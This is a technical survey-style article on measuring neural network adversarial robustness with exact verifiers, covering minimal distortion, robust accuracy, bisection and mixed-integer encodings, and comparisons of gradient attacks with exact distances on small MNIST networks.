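# Measuring adversarial robustness with exact neural network verifiers

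## Adversarial examples, verifiers and the two quantities measured

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) named these altered images "adversarial examples" and reported that one network's adversarial examples often fool other networks too, even networks trained on different images. Since then, researchers have wanted to measure robustness, meaning how much an image must change before the network gets it wrong, and how many images the network still classifies correctly under every small change. They usually use an attack, which is a program that searches for adversarial examples. A failed attack doesn't prove that there are none, because a better attack may find one.

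A verifier is a program that analyzes all the allowed changes at once and tries to prove that none of them alters the answer. Given enough time, a complete (or exact) verifier always either proves this or finds an adversarial example. It can therefore measure robustness exactly on networks small enough for it to finish.

### Margin, norm and radius

A classifier computes a score s(x, c) for every class c and answers with the class that scores highest. For an image x with correct label y, the margin at a nearby image x′ is the lead of the correct class over its best rival:

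m(x′) = s(x′, y) − max s(x′, c), taken over all classes c other than y

A positive margin means a correct answer, and a tie counts here as an error. An adversarial example for a correctly classified x is an allowed x′ with m(x′) ≤ 0.

Defining which changes to an image x are allowed requires a measure of distance. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The radius ε is the largest distance allowed, and the images within it form the ε-ball around x. The choice of norm affects which images are in the ball. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and an ℓ1 distance of 78.4, while turning one black pixel white gives a distance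 of 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains only the first change, and an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 contains only the second. Neither norm accurately models what people see. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) call the choice of distance a difficult question and adopt the usual norms for consistency with earlier work.

The radius can be very small. In a well-known example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, labelled a photograph by moving pixel values up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. They attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixels and the weights have average size a. Moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its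 weight's sign shifts the score by εan. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

### Minimal distortion and robust accuracy

The minimal distortion of an image is its distance to the nearest adversarial example:

ρ(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, taken over all valid images x′ with m(x′) ≤ 0

If the network already misclassifies x, then ρ(x) = 0. Robust accuracy describes a whole test set of N images at one chosen radius:

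R(ε) = (1/N) × the number of test images x with m(x′) > 0 for every valid x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, set out both quantities as alternative ways to evaluate a defense. They are closely linked. An image withstands every perturbation of size ε exactly when its nearest adversarial example lies further away than ε, so

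R(ε) = (1/N) × the number of test images x with ρ(x) > ε

The minimal distortions of all test images therefore determine robust accuracy at every radius. Suppose five images have minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.15. Ordinary accuracy, R(0), is 80%, and robust accuracy is 40% at radius 0.05 and 20% at radius 0.1. Recovering the distribution of minimal distortions requires robust accuracy at every radius, because R at a single radius gives only the fraction of images with minimal distortions above that radius.

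Papers often report the mean minimal distortion, which equals the area under the curve of R(ε). Two networks with the same mean can differ in robust accuracy at a given radius. The mean in the example is 0.06, and a second network whose five nearest adversarial examples were all at distance 0.06 would have the same mean. Its robust accuracy would be 100% at radius 0.05 and zero at radius 0.1, so it would be more robust than the first network at the smaller radius and less robust at the larger one.

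*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) gave an early version of these measures. It named the distance ρ "pointwise robustness" and defined "adversarial frequency" as the probability that ρ ≤ ε for an image drawn at random. Its second statistic, "adversarial severity", is the average of ρ among the images that fail at radius ε. Unlike the formulas above, these definitions count any change from the network's original answer, whether or not that answer was right. The two conventions therefore differ only for misclassified images, and a network could score well on adversarial frequency despite many wrong answers if perturbations within ε rarely changed them.

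For a linear classifier with two classes, the minimal distortion can be calculated without a search. The worst perturbation of size ε in the ℓ∞ norm lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the minimal distortion is the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% to 99% at radius 0.25, and because their attack is exact for this model, the remaining 1% is its true robust accuracy over the ball. Deeper networks are nonlinear, so the gradient at x no longer points reliably to the nearest error.

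### Bounds from below and from above

When an attack on a deep network finds an adversarial example, a closer one may exist, so the distance to the example found is an upper bound on minimal distortion. Accuracy under attack is likewise an upper bound on robust accuracy. The test images that the attack breaks are not robust, but some of the others may have adversarial examples that the attack missed.

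The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes repeated steps that increase the network's loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, and moves the image back into the ball whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The result is decent evidence about such attacks, but they also conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist, and no number of restarts can rule these out.

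Incomplete verifiers provide lower bounds. The set of outputs that a network can produce over an ε-ball around an image has a complicated shape, so an incomplete verifier encloses it in a larger, simpler set. If the larger set contains no wrong answer, neither does the true set, and the image is robust. If it does contain one, that answer may lie outside the true set, so the result is inconclusive. According to Tjeng and colleagues, an incomplete verifier certifies only a fraction of the robust inputs. A complete verifier uses the exact set of outputs.

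For a single image and for a whole test set, the three kinds of number always fall in the same order:

- certified radius ≤ minimal distortion ≤ distance found by an attack
- share of images certified ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Suppose an incomplete verifier certifies 700 of 1,000 test images and an attack breaks 200, including those the network misclassifies without any attack. Robust accuracy is then between 70% and 80%. A complete verifier can determine whether each of the remaining 100 images is robust, which gives the exact robust accuracy unless it runs out of time on some of them. The exact value also shows how far off the two faster methods were. The attack gap is the attack's estimate minus the exact value, and the certificate gap is the exact value minus the incomplete verifier's guarantee.

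Bastani and colleagues computed their estimates with linear programs, but they searched only the region around each image where the network is linear. The nearest adversarial example may lie outside that region, so their distances are upper bounds, like those found by an attack. A method that uses linear programming therefore does not necessarily give lower bounds.

### A finite search, and an NP-complete one

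Exact answers are possible because most networks in this field are built from ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it passes a positive input through unchanged (on) and turns a negative one into zero (off). Fixing which ReLUs are on and which are off makes the whole network a single linear function. Checking whether an ℓ∞ ball contains an adversarial example with that on/off pattern then means solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so the search must end, but for 300 ReLUs that limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

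No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, which introduced an early complete verifier, argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof relied on guessing an adversarial input and checking it, but they did not show that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, closed this gap by guessing the on/off pattern instead and solving a linear program for the rest. They also fixed the other half of the proof, which translates logical formulas into networks, and showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

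Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether an ℓ∞ ball contains an adversarial example is NP-complete, so deciding whether it contains none is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is a short proof that the network is not robust in that ball, since anyone can check it by running the network once. Robustness has no comparably short proof in general unless NP = coNP, which is widely believed to be false.

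Later work has closed several possible escapes:

- **Few inputs.** Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, considered networks with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer. Such a network can have on the order of n to the power (ℓ − 1)d linear pieces, and going through them one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, if a standard hypothesis about the hardness of logical satisfiability holds.
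- **Narrow layers.** *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks only four units wide that take a single number as input.
- **Random noise on the weights.** One might hope that hard cases depend on exact numerical coincidences. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that small random changes to every weight do not make all cases easy, again under a standard assumption.

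These hardness results concern the worst case, and Soltanalian explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Within a small ball around an input, many ReLUs are stable, meaning they never switch between active and inactive. The verifier need not consider both states of a stable ReLU, which Tjeng and colleagues give as one reason their verifier could handle some networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

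### Defenses that only attacks had tested

The demand for exact numbers came from research on defenses, where two training methods recur. Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images and trains the network to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. Because the attack may miss the worst perturbation, this method minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Certified training minimises an upper bound on that loss, computed in much the same way as an incomplete verifier's guarantee. When the upper bound is low enough, it proves that no allowed perturbation changes the network's answer.

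For most other defenses, the only evidence was that known attacks failed, and the test often used the same attack that the defense had trained on. Bastani and colleagues showed in 2016 how this can go wrong by training a network further on adversarial examples from one attack. The network became more robust when measured with that attack, but not when measured with their own method.

The best-known case came two years later. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients: the defense left the adversarial examples in place and spoiled the gradient that attacks use to find them. Some defenses, for instance, passed the image through a processing step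 that has no useful derivative. The new attack ran that step as normal in the forward direction and replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Against attacks adapted in this way, and at the radii that the defenses' own authors had chosen, four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy, two to 5% and 9%, and one to 55%. (For defenses that also included adversarial training, these figures leave it out.)

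Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training withstood attack, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. This figure is accuracy under attack, and the experiment could not measure how far below it the true robust accuracy lay.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one, and cautioned that the list might not catch every case. Other researchers nonetheless began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient evidence against obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not describe every kind of obfuscation and so cannot establish whether a defense works. Defenses also continued to be broken, and Marro and Lombardi list examples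 from 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2022.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that no method can. Carlini and colleagues proposed using a complete verifier to show this. Their method applies the defense to a network small enough to verify, then computes the exact distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example with and without the defense. If the distance grows, the gain holds against every future attack on that network and those images, but it is not guaranteed for larger networks.

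## How the distance to the nearest adversarial example is computed

A complete verifier determines whether the ε-ball around an image x contains an adversarial example for one chosen radius ε. There are two ways to find the minimal distortion ρ(x), which is the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example. Bisection runs the verifier at different radii until ρ(x) is confined to a narrow range. In direct minimisation, a solver minimises the distance from x to a misclassified image, with the network encoded as part of the constraints. Both methods can be followed by hand on a network with a single input.

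### A network with one input

Suppose the original input is x = 0 and the margin of the correct class is

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.25·ReLU(−x)

In this example a zero margin counts as a correct answer, so an error requires m(x) < 0. The ReLUs switch at 0 and at 1, which cuts the line into three pieces:

- For x ≤ 0, m(x) = 1 + 0.25x, which falls to zero at x = −4.
- Between 0 and 1, m(x) = 1 + x, which never drops below 1.
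- For x ≥ 1, m(x) = 1 + x − 3(x − 1) = 4 − 2x, which falls to zero at x = 2.

Errors begin just beyond 2 on the right and just beyond −4 on the left, so the exact distance is 2.

Gradient descent on the margin gives a distance of 4 instead. The slope is 0.25 just to the left of 0 and 1 just to the right, so the margin falls towards the left on both sides. Descent that starts near 0 therefore moves left and stops at x = −4. To reach the nearer errors, it would first have to climb to the peak at x = 1, where the margin is 2. Random restarts help only if one lands beyond that peak. At radius 3, a start drawn uniformly from [−3, 3] has a one in three chance of doing so, and the other runs end at x = −3, where the margin is still 0.25.

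### Bisection

Bisection works because the balls around an image are nested, so if one contains an adversarial example, every larger one does too. The procedure has four steps.

1. Set the lower end of an interval to 0 and the upper end to the distance of an adversarial example found by an attack.
2. Run the verifier at the midpoint of the interval.
3. If the verifier proves robustness, raise the lower end to the midpoint. If it returns an adversarial example, bring the upper end down to the midpoint.
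4. Stop once the interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and otherwise go back to step 2.

In the example, the attack's distance gives the starting interval [0, 4]. With a tolerance of 0.001 the search runs as follows:

| Query | Radius | Smallest margin in the ball | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | robust | [2, 4] |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | adversarial example | [2, 3] |
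| 3 | 2.5 | −1 | adversarial example | [2, 2.5] |
| 4 | 2.25 | −0.5 | adversarial example | [2, 2.25] |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 2.00098 | −0.00195 | adversarial example | [2, 2.00098] |

Each query halves the interval, so its width after n queries is 4/2ⁿ. The width is 0.00195 after 11 queries and 0.00098 after 12, so the search takes 12 queries. If a tie counted as an error, as it does elsewhere in this field, query 1 would return x = 2 and the search would end at [1.99902, 2], also after 12 queries.

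*Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to translate each query about a real network into constraints for the Reluplex verifier. The ball becomes a set of linear constraints on the pixels, and the network becomes linear equations together with its ReLUs. The query also negates the property to be proved, requiring the network to get the answer wrong. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is an adversarial example, and if there is none, the network is robust in that ball.

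Carlini and colleagues ran this search with Reluplex, starting from the distance found by an iterative attack and stopping once the interval was narrower than 0.001. The starting distance matters because each query is slow and a wider interval needs more of them. On their normally trained network, the attack's average distance was 0.063 in the ℓ∞ norm, which takes 6 halvings, and 7.55 in the ℓ1 norm, which takes 13. Each ℓ1 query was also slower. Reluplex has no absolute-value operation, so the team wrote |z| as ReLU(2z) − z, which added 784 ReLUs, one per pixel, to a network that had fewer than 100.

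When no attack distance is available, the search can find an upper end for its interval by increasing the radius. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025), which studies networks with two-valued weights and activations, doubles the radius after each successful proof until one fails, then repeatedly halves the interval. The search lowers the radius whether the solver finds an adversarial example or reaches its time limit, so there may be no adversarial example at the upper end of the resulting interval.

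The same thing happens when the verifier is incomplete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, describes a bisection of this kind with a verifier called FastLin. The bisection raises the lower end whenever FastLin certifies the radius and otherwise reduces the upper end, even though no adversarial example has been found. It converges on the largest radius that FastLin can certify, which may be well below ρ(x).

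With a complete verifier, the queries tend to get harder as the interval closes. At a radius just below ρ(x), the network is robust, but some allowed images come very close to being misclassified, and the verifier has to prove that none of them is. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, use this to build hard test queries with known answers. They compute the exact distance for an image and then set the radius slightly below it.

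### Several radii at once

A single slow query holds up ordinary bisection, which needs each answer before it can choose the next radius. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues instead use k-binary search, which runs k queries in parallel at radii that divide the remaining interval into k + 1 equal parts. A proof of robustness at one radius also settles every smaller radius, and an adversarial example settles every larger one, so the search can cancel any queries still running at those radii.

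With k = 2, the search over the interval [0, 4] in the example starts with queries at 1.33 and 2.67. The verifier proves robustness at 1.33 and finds an error at 2.67, which leaves a third of the interval to search. Reaching 0.001 takes 8 rounds instead of 12, but up to 16 queries. The search therefore finishes sooner but uses more computation.

Bosman and colleagues measured this trade-off for 12 networks on MNIST training images, with a limit of one hour per query. They searched a grid of 200 radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

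| Queries in parallel (k) | Average queries per image | Average processor time | Average elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 s | 9,781 s |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 s | 6,717 s |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 s | 5,574 s |
| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 s | 4,433 s |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 s | 5,878 s |

Eight parallel queries cut the waiting time by more than half but used 2.7 times as much processor time. Sixteen were slower than eight, which Bosman and colleagues attribute to each query having less memory. All five settings eventually gave the same distances.

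Bisection over 200 values should need at most 8 queries, but the average was 12.7. The theory behind k-binary search assumes that at most one query goes unanswered, but about 9% of the 107,495 queries in this experiment ran out of time or memory. The method also requires stopping queries partway through, which was impractical with a verifier running on graphics processors, so the team returned to ordinary bisection for their larger networks.

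### The network as a mixed-integer program

Minimising the distance directly requires expressing the whole network in a form that an optimisation solver accepts. One such form is a mixed-integer program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints, and some variables that can take only whole-number values. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated.

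Let z be the input of a ReLU and y = max(0, z) its output, and suppose that z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable a, equal to 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with the first forces y = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. If a = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ z, which together with the second forces y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. In each case, the remaining inequality holds automatically because l and u bound z.

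The program also keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 and requires some wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. What it minimises depends on the norm:

- **ℓ∞:** minimise a single variable t, subject to t ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and t ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j. At the optimum, t is the largest change to any pixel.
- **ℓ1:** give every pixel its own variable dⱼ with the same two inequalities, and minimise the sum of all dⱼ.
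- **ℓ2:** minimise the sum of (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)² and take the square root at the end. The objective is now quadratic, so it needs a solver that supports quadratic objectives.

None of these adds a binary variable, so the number of on/off choices is the same for every norm. The ℓ1 version is now standard enough that other research uses it as a test problem. *FormuEvo* (2026), for example, includes it among the programs for which it uses a language model to find formulations that solvers can handle faster.

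### Bounds, relaxations and branching

The inequalities for a ReLU contain l and u, so the verifier must compute them before the main search starts. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each unit and ignores any connection between units. Applied to the whole network, it is also the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes.

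In the one-input example, take a radius r greater than 1, so that x lies in [−r, r]. Then ReLU(x) is at least 0, ReLU(x − 1) is at most r − 1, and ReLU(−x) is at most r. Putting the worst value of each into the margin gives

m(x) ≥ 1 + 0 − 3(r − 1) − 0.25r = 4 − 3.25r

This stays at or above zero up to r = 4/3.25, so interval bounds certify a radius of 1.23. The estimate is pessimistic because it combines values that can't occur together. ReLU(x − 1) is largest at x = r, and ReLU(−x) is largest at x = −r.

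Linear programming gives a better bound. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities no longer force the point (z, y) onto the bent line of the ReLU. They confine it to the triangle between that line and the straight segment joining its endpoints, where

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For ReLU(x − 1) the input lies between −r − 1 and r − 1, so the output is at most (r − 1)(x + r)/(2r). For ReLU(−x) the input lies between −r and r, so the output is at most (r − x)/2. ReLU(x) enters the margin with a plus sign, so its smallest value matters, which is max(0, x). Together these give

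m(x) ≥ 1 + max(0, x) − 3(r − 1)(x + r)/(2r) − (r − x)/8

For any r between 12/11 and 4, the right-hand side is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 1 − 1.5(r − 1) − r/8 = 2.5 − 1.625r. This reaches zero at r = 2.5/1.625, so the triangle relaxation certifies robustness up to r ≈ 1.54. Unlike interval arithmetic, the linear program uses the same value of x for all three units, but it still allows each unit outputs that a real ReLU would not produce from the same input.

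The solver finds the exact distance by branch and bound. It relaxes all the binary variables and computes the smallest distance that the relaxed program allows, which is a lower bound on the true distance. It then fixes one ReLU as on in one subproblem and off in another, and repeats the process for each. It discards a subproblem once its lower bound is at least as large as the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* describes branch and bound as the usual basis of complete verifiers.

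In the example, the attack's result limits the search to [−4, 4]. Over that range the relaxed margin at x = 0 is 2.5 − 1.625 × 4 = −4, so the relaxation permits an error at distance 0 and has ruled out nothing. One split on ReLU(x − 1) is enough to finish:

- **Off (x ≤ 1).** ReLU(x − 1) is zero. With x in [−4, 1], the triangle gives ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.8(1 − x), so for negative x the margin is at least 1 − 0.2(1 − x) = 0.8 + 0.2x. This reaches zero only at x = −4, and for positive x the margin stays above zero. The distance in this half is 4.
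- **On (x ≥ 1).** With x in [1, 4], all three ReLUs are fixed and the margin is exactly 4 − 2x, which reaches zero at x = 2. The distance in this half is 2.

The smaller of the two is the exact answer.

### What governs the cost

Each binary variable can double the number of subproblems, so a verifier gains most by removing variables before the search begins. A ReLU with u ≤ 0 or l ≥ 0 is stable and needs no binary variable. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is stable at every radius up to 1 and unstable beyond it.

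The verifier can also drop whole classes. If the highest score a wrong class could reach is below the lowest score some other class could reach, the wrong class can never have the highest score, so the verifier removes its comparison with the correct class from the program. Tjeng and colleagues found that running time correlates more closely with the numbers of unstable ReLUs and remaining classes than with the size of the network. Two of their networks with identical architectures differed almost fortyfold in mean running time.

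Tighter bounds leave fewer unstable ReLUs but take longer to compute. Their verifier, called MIPVerify, therefore starts with interval arithmetic for every unit and solves linear programs only for those units whose sign is still uncertain. Tjeng and colleagues tested the value of this and two other measures by removing them one at a time. The task was to settle robustness on MNIST images at a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, which took 3.5 seconds per image with everything in place:

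- Without the progressive tightening, the mean rose to 7.8 seconds.
- When the verifier computed its bounds over all valid images, instead of only those within the radius, it rose to 58 seconds.
- When it replaced l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of their absolute values, it rose to 4,598 seconds.

Symmetric bounds make the triangle relaxation of a ReLU especially loose. When the input is zero, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows an output of up to 0.91 with bounds of l = −1 and u = 10, and up to 5 with bounds of −10 and 10. This excess loosens the bounds of every unit in the next layer that depends on this one.

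The second result matters for minimal distortion because a yes/no query comes with a radius, which the verifier can use to tighten every bound. Direct minimisation starts without a radius, so its bounds have to hold over all valid images unless an attack has already limited the distance, as in the example. A good attack therefore reduces the work in both methods, by shortening the interval for bisection and tightening the bounds for direct minimisation.

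On small MNIST networks, MIPVerify found minimal ℓ∞ distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from an earlier publication by another group, so hardware differences may explain part of the speedup, but they are very unlikely to explain most of it.

### Direct minimisation in Marabou

Bisection discards most of the verifier's work after each query. The verifier starts afresh each time, even though queries at neighbouring radii cover nearly the same images. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) set out to avoid this by turning an existing verifier, Marabou, into an optimiser. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, fixes ReLUs as on or off one at a time and solves a linear program after each choice.

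Marabou stops at the first adversarial example it finds. The modified version, MarabouOpt, records the distance of that example and keeps searching. For each partial assignment of ReLUs to on or off, it solves a relaxed program that gives a lower bound on the distance. If the bound is no smaller than the recorded distance, it abandons the branch. If the solution of the relaxed program also satisfies the exact ReLU constraints, it is optimal for that branch. Otherwise, MarabouOpt splits the branch again. Once every ReLU is fixed, the relaxation is exact, so the search always ends.

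Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with ordinary bisection using the unmodified Marabou. The first set of problems used MNIST networks with up to 800 ReLUs and limited the ℓ∞ search to radius 0.05. The second used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The task there was to find the smallest change to just one of the five inputs that produces a specified unwanted output. Each problem had a two-hour limit.

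| Method | MNIST problems solved (of 200) | ACAS Xu problems solved (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 61 | 138 |
| Bisection with Marabou | 29 | 123 |
| MarabouOpt | 14 | 174 |

Direct minimisation in Marabou clearly beat bisection on the aircraft networks but solved only half as many image problems as bisection did. Strong and colleagues call the second result surprising and don't explain it. So the argument about wasted work, though sound, isn't enough to predict which method will be faster on a given network. Even the best of the three methods finished fewer than a third of the MNIST problems.

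Bisection works with any verifier that returns yes or no, so a researcher can switch to a faster one as soon as it becomes available. Bosman and colleagues give this advantage, which running times don't capture, as their reason for preferring bisection.

### Targeted and untargeted distances

The minimal distortion defined earlier is untargeted, which means that any wrong answer will do. Many experiments compute a targeted distance instead, the distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to one particular wrong class k. In a mixed-integer program the simplest condition is that class k scores at least as high as the correct class y:

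ρₖ(x) = min ‖x′ − x‖, taken over all valid images x′ with s(x′, k) ≥ s(x′, y)

The untargeted distance is the smallest of these:

ρ(x) = min ρₖ(x), taken over all classes k other than y

Troxell and colleagues compute exact ℓ∞ distances this way, with one program for each wrong class. Tjeng and colleagues can also compute the distance with a single program, using one binary variable per wrong class to select the highest-scoring one.

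Papers define the targeted distance slightly differently. *FormuEvo* requires only that class k score at least as high as the correct class y, as in the formula above, while Carlini and colleagues require class k to score highest. An image on which k outscores y but a third class outscores both meets only *FormuEvo*'s condition, so that condition can give a shorter distance for class k. The minimum over all wrong classes is the same under both definitions, because it is the distance to the nearest image that the network gets wrong.

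The difference between targeted and untargeted distances matters more when papers report averages. Suppose the distances from an image to three wrong classes are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.10. Its minimal distortion is 0.03, but its average targeted distance is 0.06. Carlini and colleagues averaged over 90 searches, one for each of the nine wrong labels of 10 images. Strong and colleagues chose one wrong label for each MNIST image. Both papers therefore report average targeted distances, which are at least as large as the mean minimal distortion for the same images. Comparing an attack with the exact distance is still fair if both target the same class.

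### How exact an exact distance is

Bisection returns an interval that contains the distance. Carlini and colleagues report the upper end, which is the distance of an actual adversarial example to within 0.001. Bosman and colleagues report the lower end, the largest radius on their grid at which the verifier proved robustness, and call it the critical ε. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds an adversarial example at 0.005, they record 0.003. The relative error is largest for the least robust images. A grid step of 0.002 is an uncertainty of 1% for an image with a minimal distortion of 0.2, and 20% for one with a minimal distortion of 0.01.

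A mixed-integer solver stops when the gap between the best solution found and the lower bound is within a tolerance, and it also accepts small violations of the constraints. Suppose it treats a = 0.00001 as zero for a ReLU with u = 1,000. The inequality y ≤ u·a then allows the ReLU to output 0.01 when it should output 0. This error is proportional to u, so tight bounds improve accuracy as well as speed.

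A small error in the margin changes the computed distance more when the margin's slope is smaller. In the one-input example, the margin falls by 2 per unit of distance at x = 2, so an error of 0.000001 in the margin changes the distance by 0.0000005. If the slope there were only 0.001, the same error would change the distance by 0.001, which equals the bisection tolerance.

The upper end of the interval comes with an adversarial example, which is easy to check. The lower end depends on the verifier's proof, and most verifiers use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors can invalidate a proof. Katz and colleagues noted this risk for Reluplex in 2017, and Troxell and colleagues still found problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers in 2026.

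## Attacks compared with the exact nearest adversarial example

Researchers can use exact distances to evaluate attacks. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance d from an image, and the nearest one is at distance ρ (the minimal distortion), the ratio d/ρ measures how far the attack was from optimal. A ratio of 1 means no attack could have found a closer one, and a ratio of 2 means an adversarial example existed at half the distance.

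### The Carlini-Wagner attack on 72 hidden units

Carlini and colleagues graded the Carlini-Wagner attack, which one of them had co-designed. To push an image x into a chosen wrong class k, the attack uses gradient descent to minimise

‖x′ − x‖ + c·g(x′), where g(x′) = max(0, max s(x′, i) − s(x′, k)), and the inner maximum is over all classes i other than k

The penalty g is positive while another class outscores k, and zero once k has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of fooling the network relative to staying close to x.

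The team took 10 MNIST images and ran the attack towards each of the nine wrong labels, which gave 90 cases. Their network had three layers of 24 hidden units and classified 97% of digits correctly. They also trained a second copy adversarially. For each case, they used Reluplex and bisection to search for the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished, and the last column is calculated from the two averages beside it.

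| Network and norm | Finished cases | Attack's average distance | Exact average distance | Mean gap per case | Gap between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% | 9.5% |
| Normal, ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% | 10.8% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% | 1.2% |

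Carlini and colleagues concluded that iterative attacks produce near-optimal adversarial examples. They took this as support for Mądry and colleagues' view that gradient-based attacks are about as good as any. They set aside the second row because so few cases finished.

The attack did much worse than average on some inputs. In many cases, the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer to the input than the one the attack found. For a handwritten 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target label. At 47%, the attack's example is almost twice as far away as the nearest one.

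When the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly on the same image for other labels, so the 90 cases are not independent. One such image can contribute up to nine poor results, and with only 10 images, the average gap could easily have been several points higher or lower.

### Local minima

Carlini and colleagues attribute the gaps to local minima. Gradient descent follows the slope at its current position, so it can settle at an adversarial example that is the closest in its immediate surroundings but not the closest overall. In the one-input network of the previous section, descent moved left and stopped at distance 4, although errors began at distance 2 on the right. When the team examined their most extreme cases, they found that for most targets, descent had also started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example.

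They tested this explanation by moving the image a small step towards the nearest adversarial example, which they knew from Reluplex, and restarting gradient descent from there. Descent then converged to the nearest example. Small steps in random directions made little difference.

Gradient descent could easily find the better solution, but only if it started from a point offset from the image in the right direction. An attacker without a verifier doesn't know that direction. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the right one. This probably explains why random steps failed, and it suggests that random restarts would do little to fix this kind of miss.

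### Averaging gaps and comparing averages

The last two columns of the table disagree because they weight the cases differently. Let dᵢ be the attack's distance in case i and ρᵢ the exact one, and define the gap as gᵢ = 1 − ρᵢ/dᵢ. The mean gap per case gives every gᵢ equal weight. The gap between the averages is

1 − (Σρᵢ)/(Σdᵢ) = (Σdᵢgᵢ)/(Σdᵢ)

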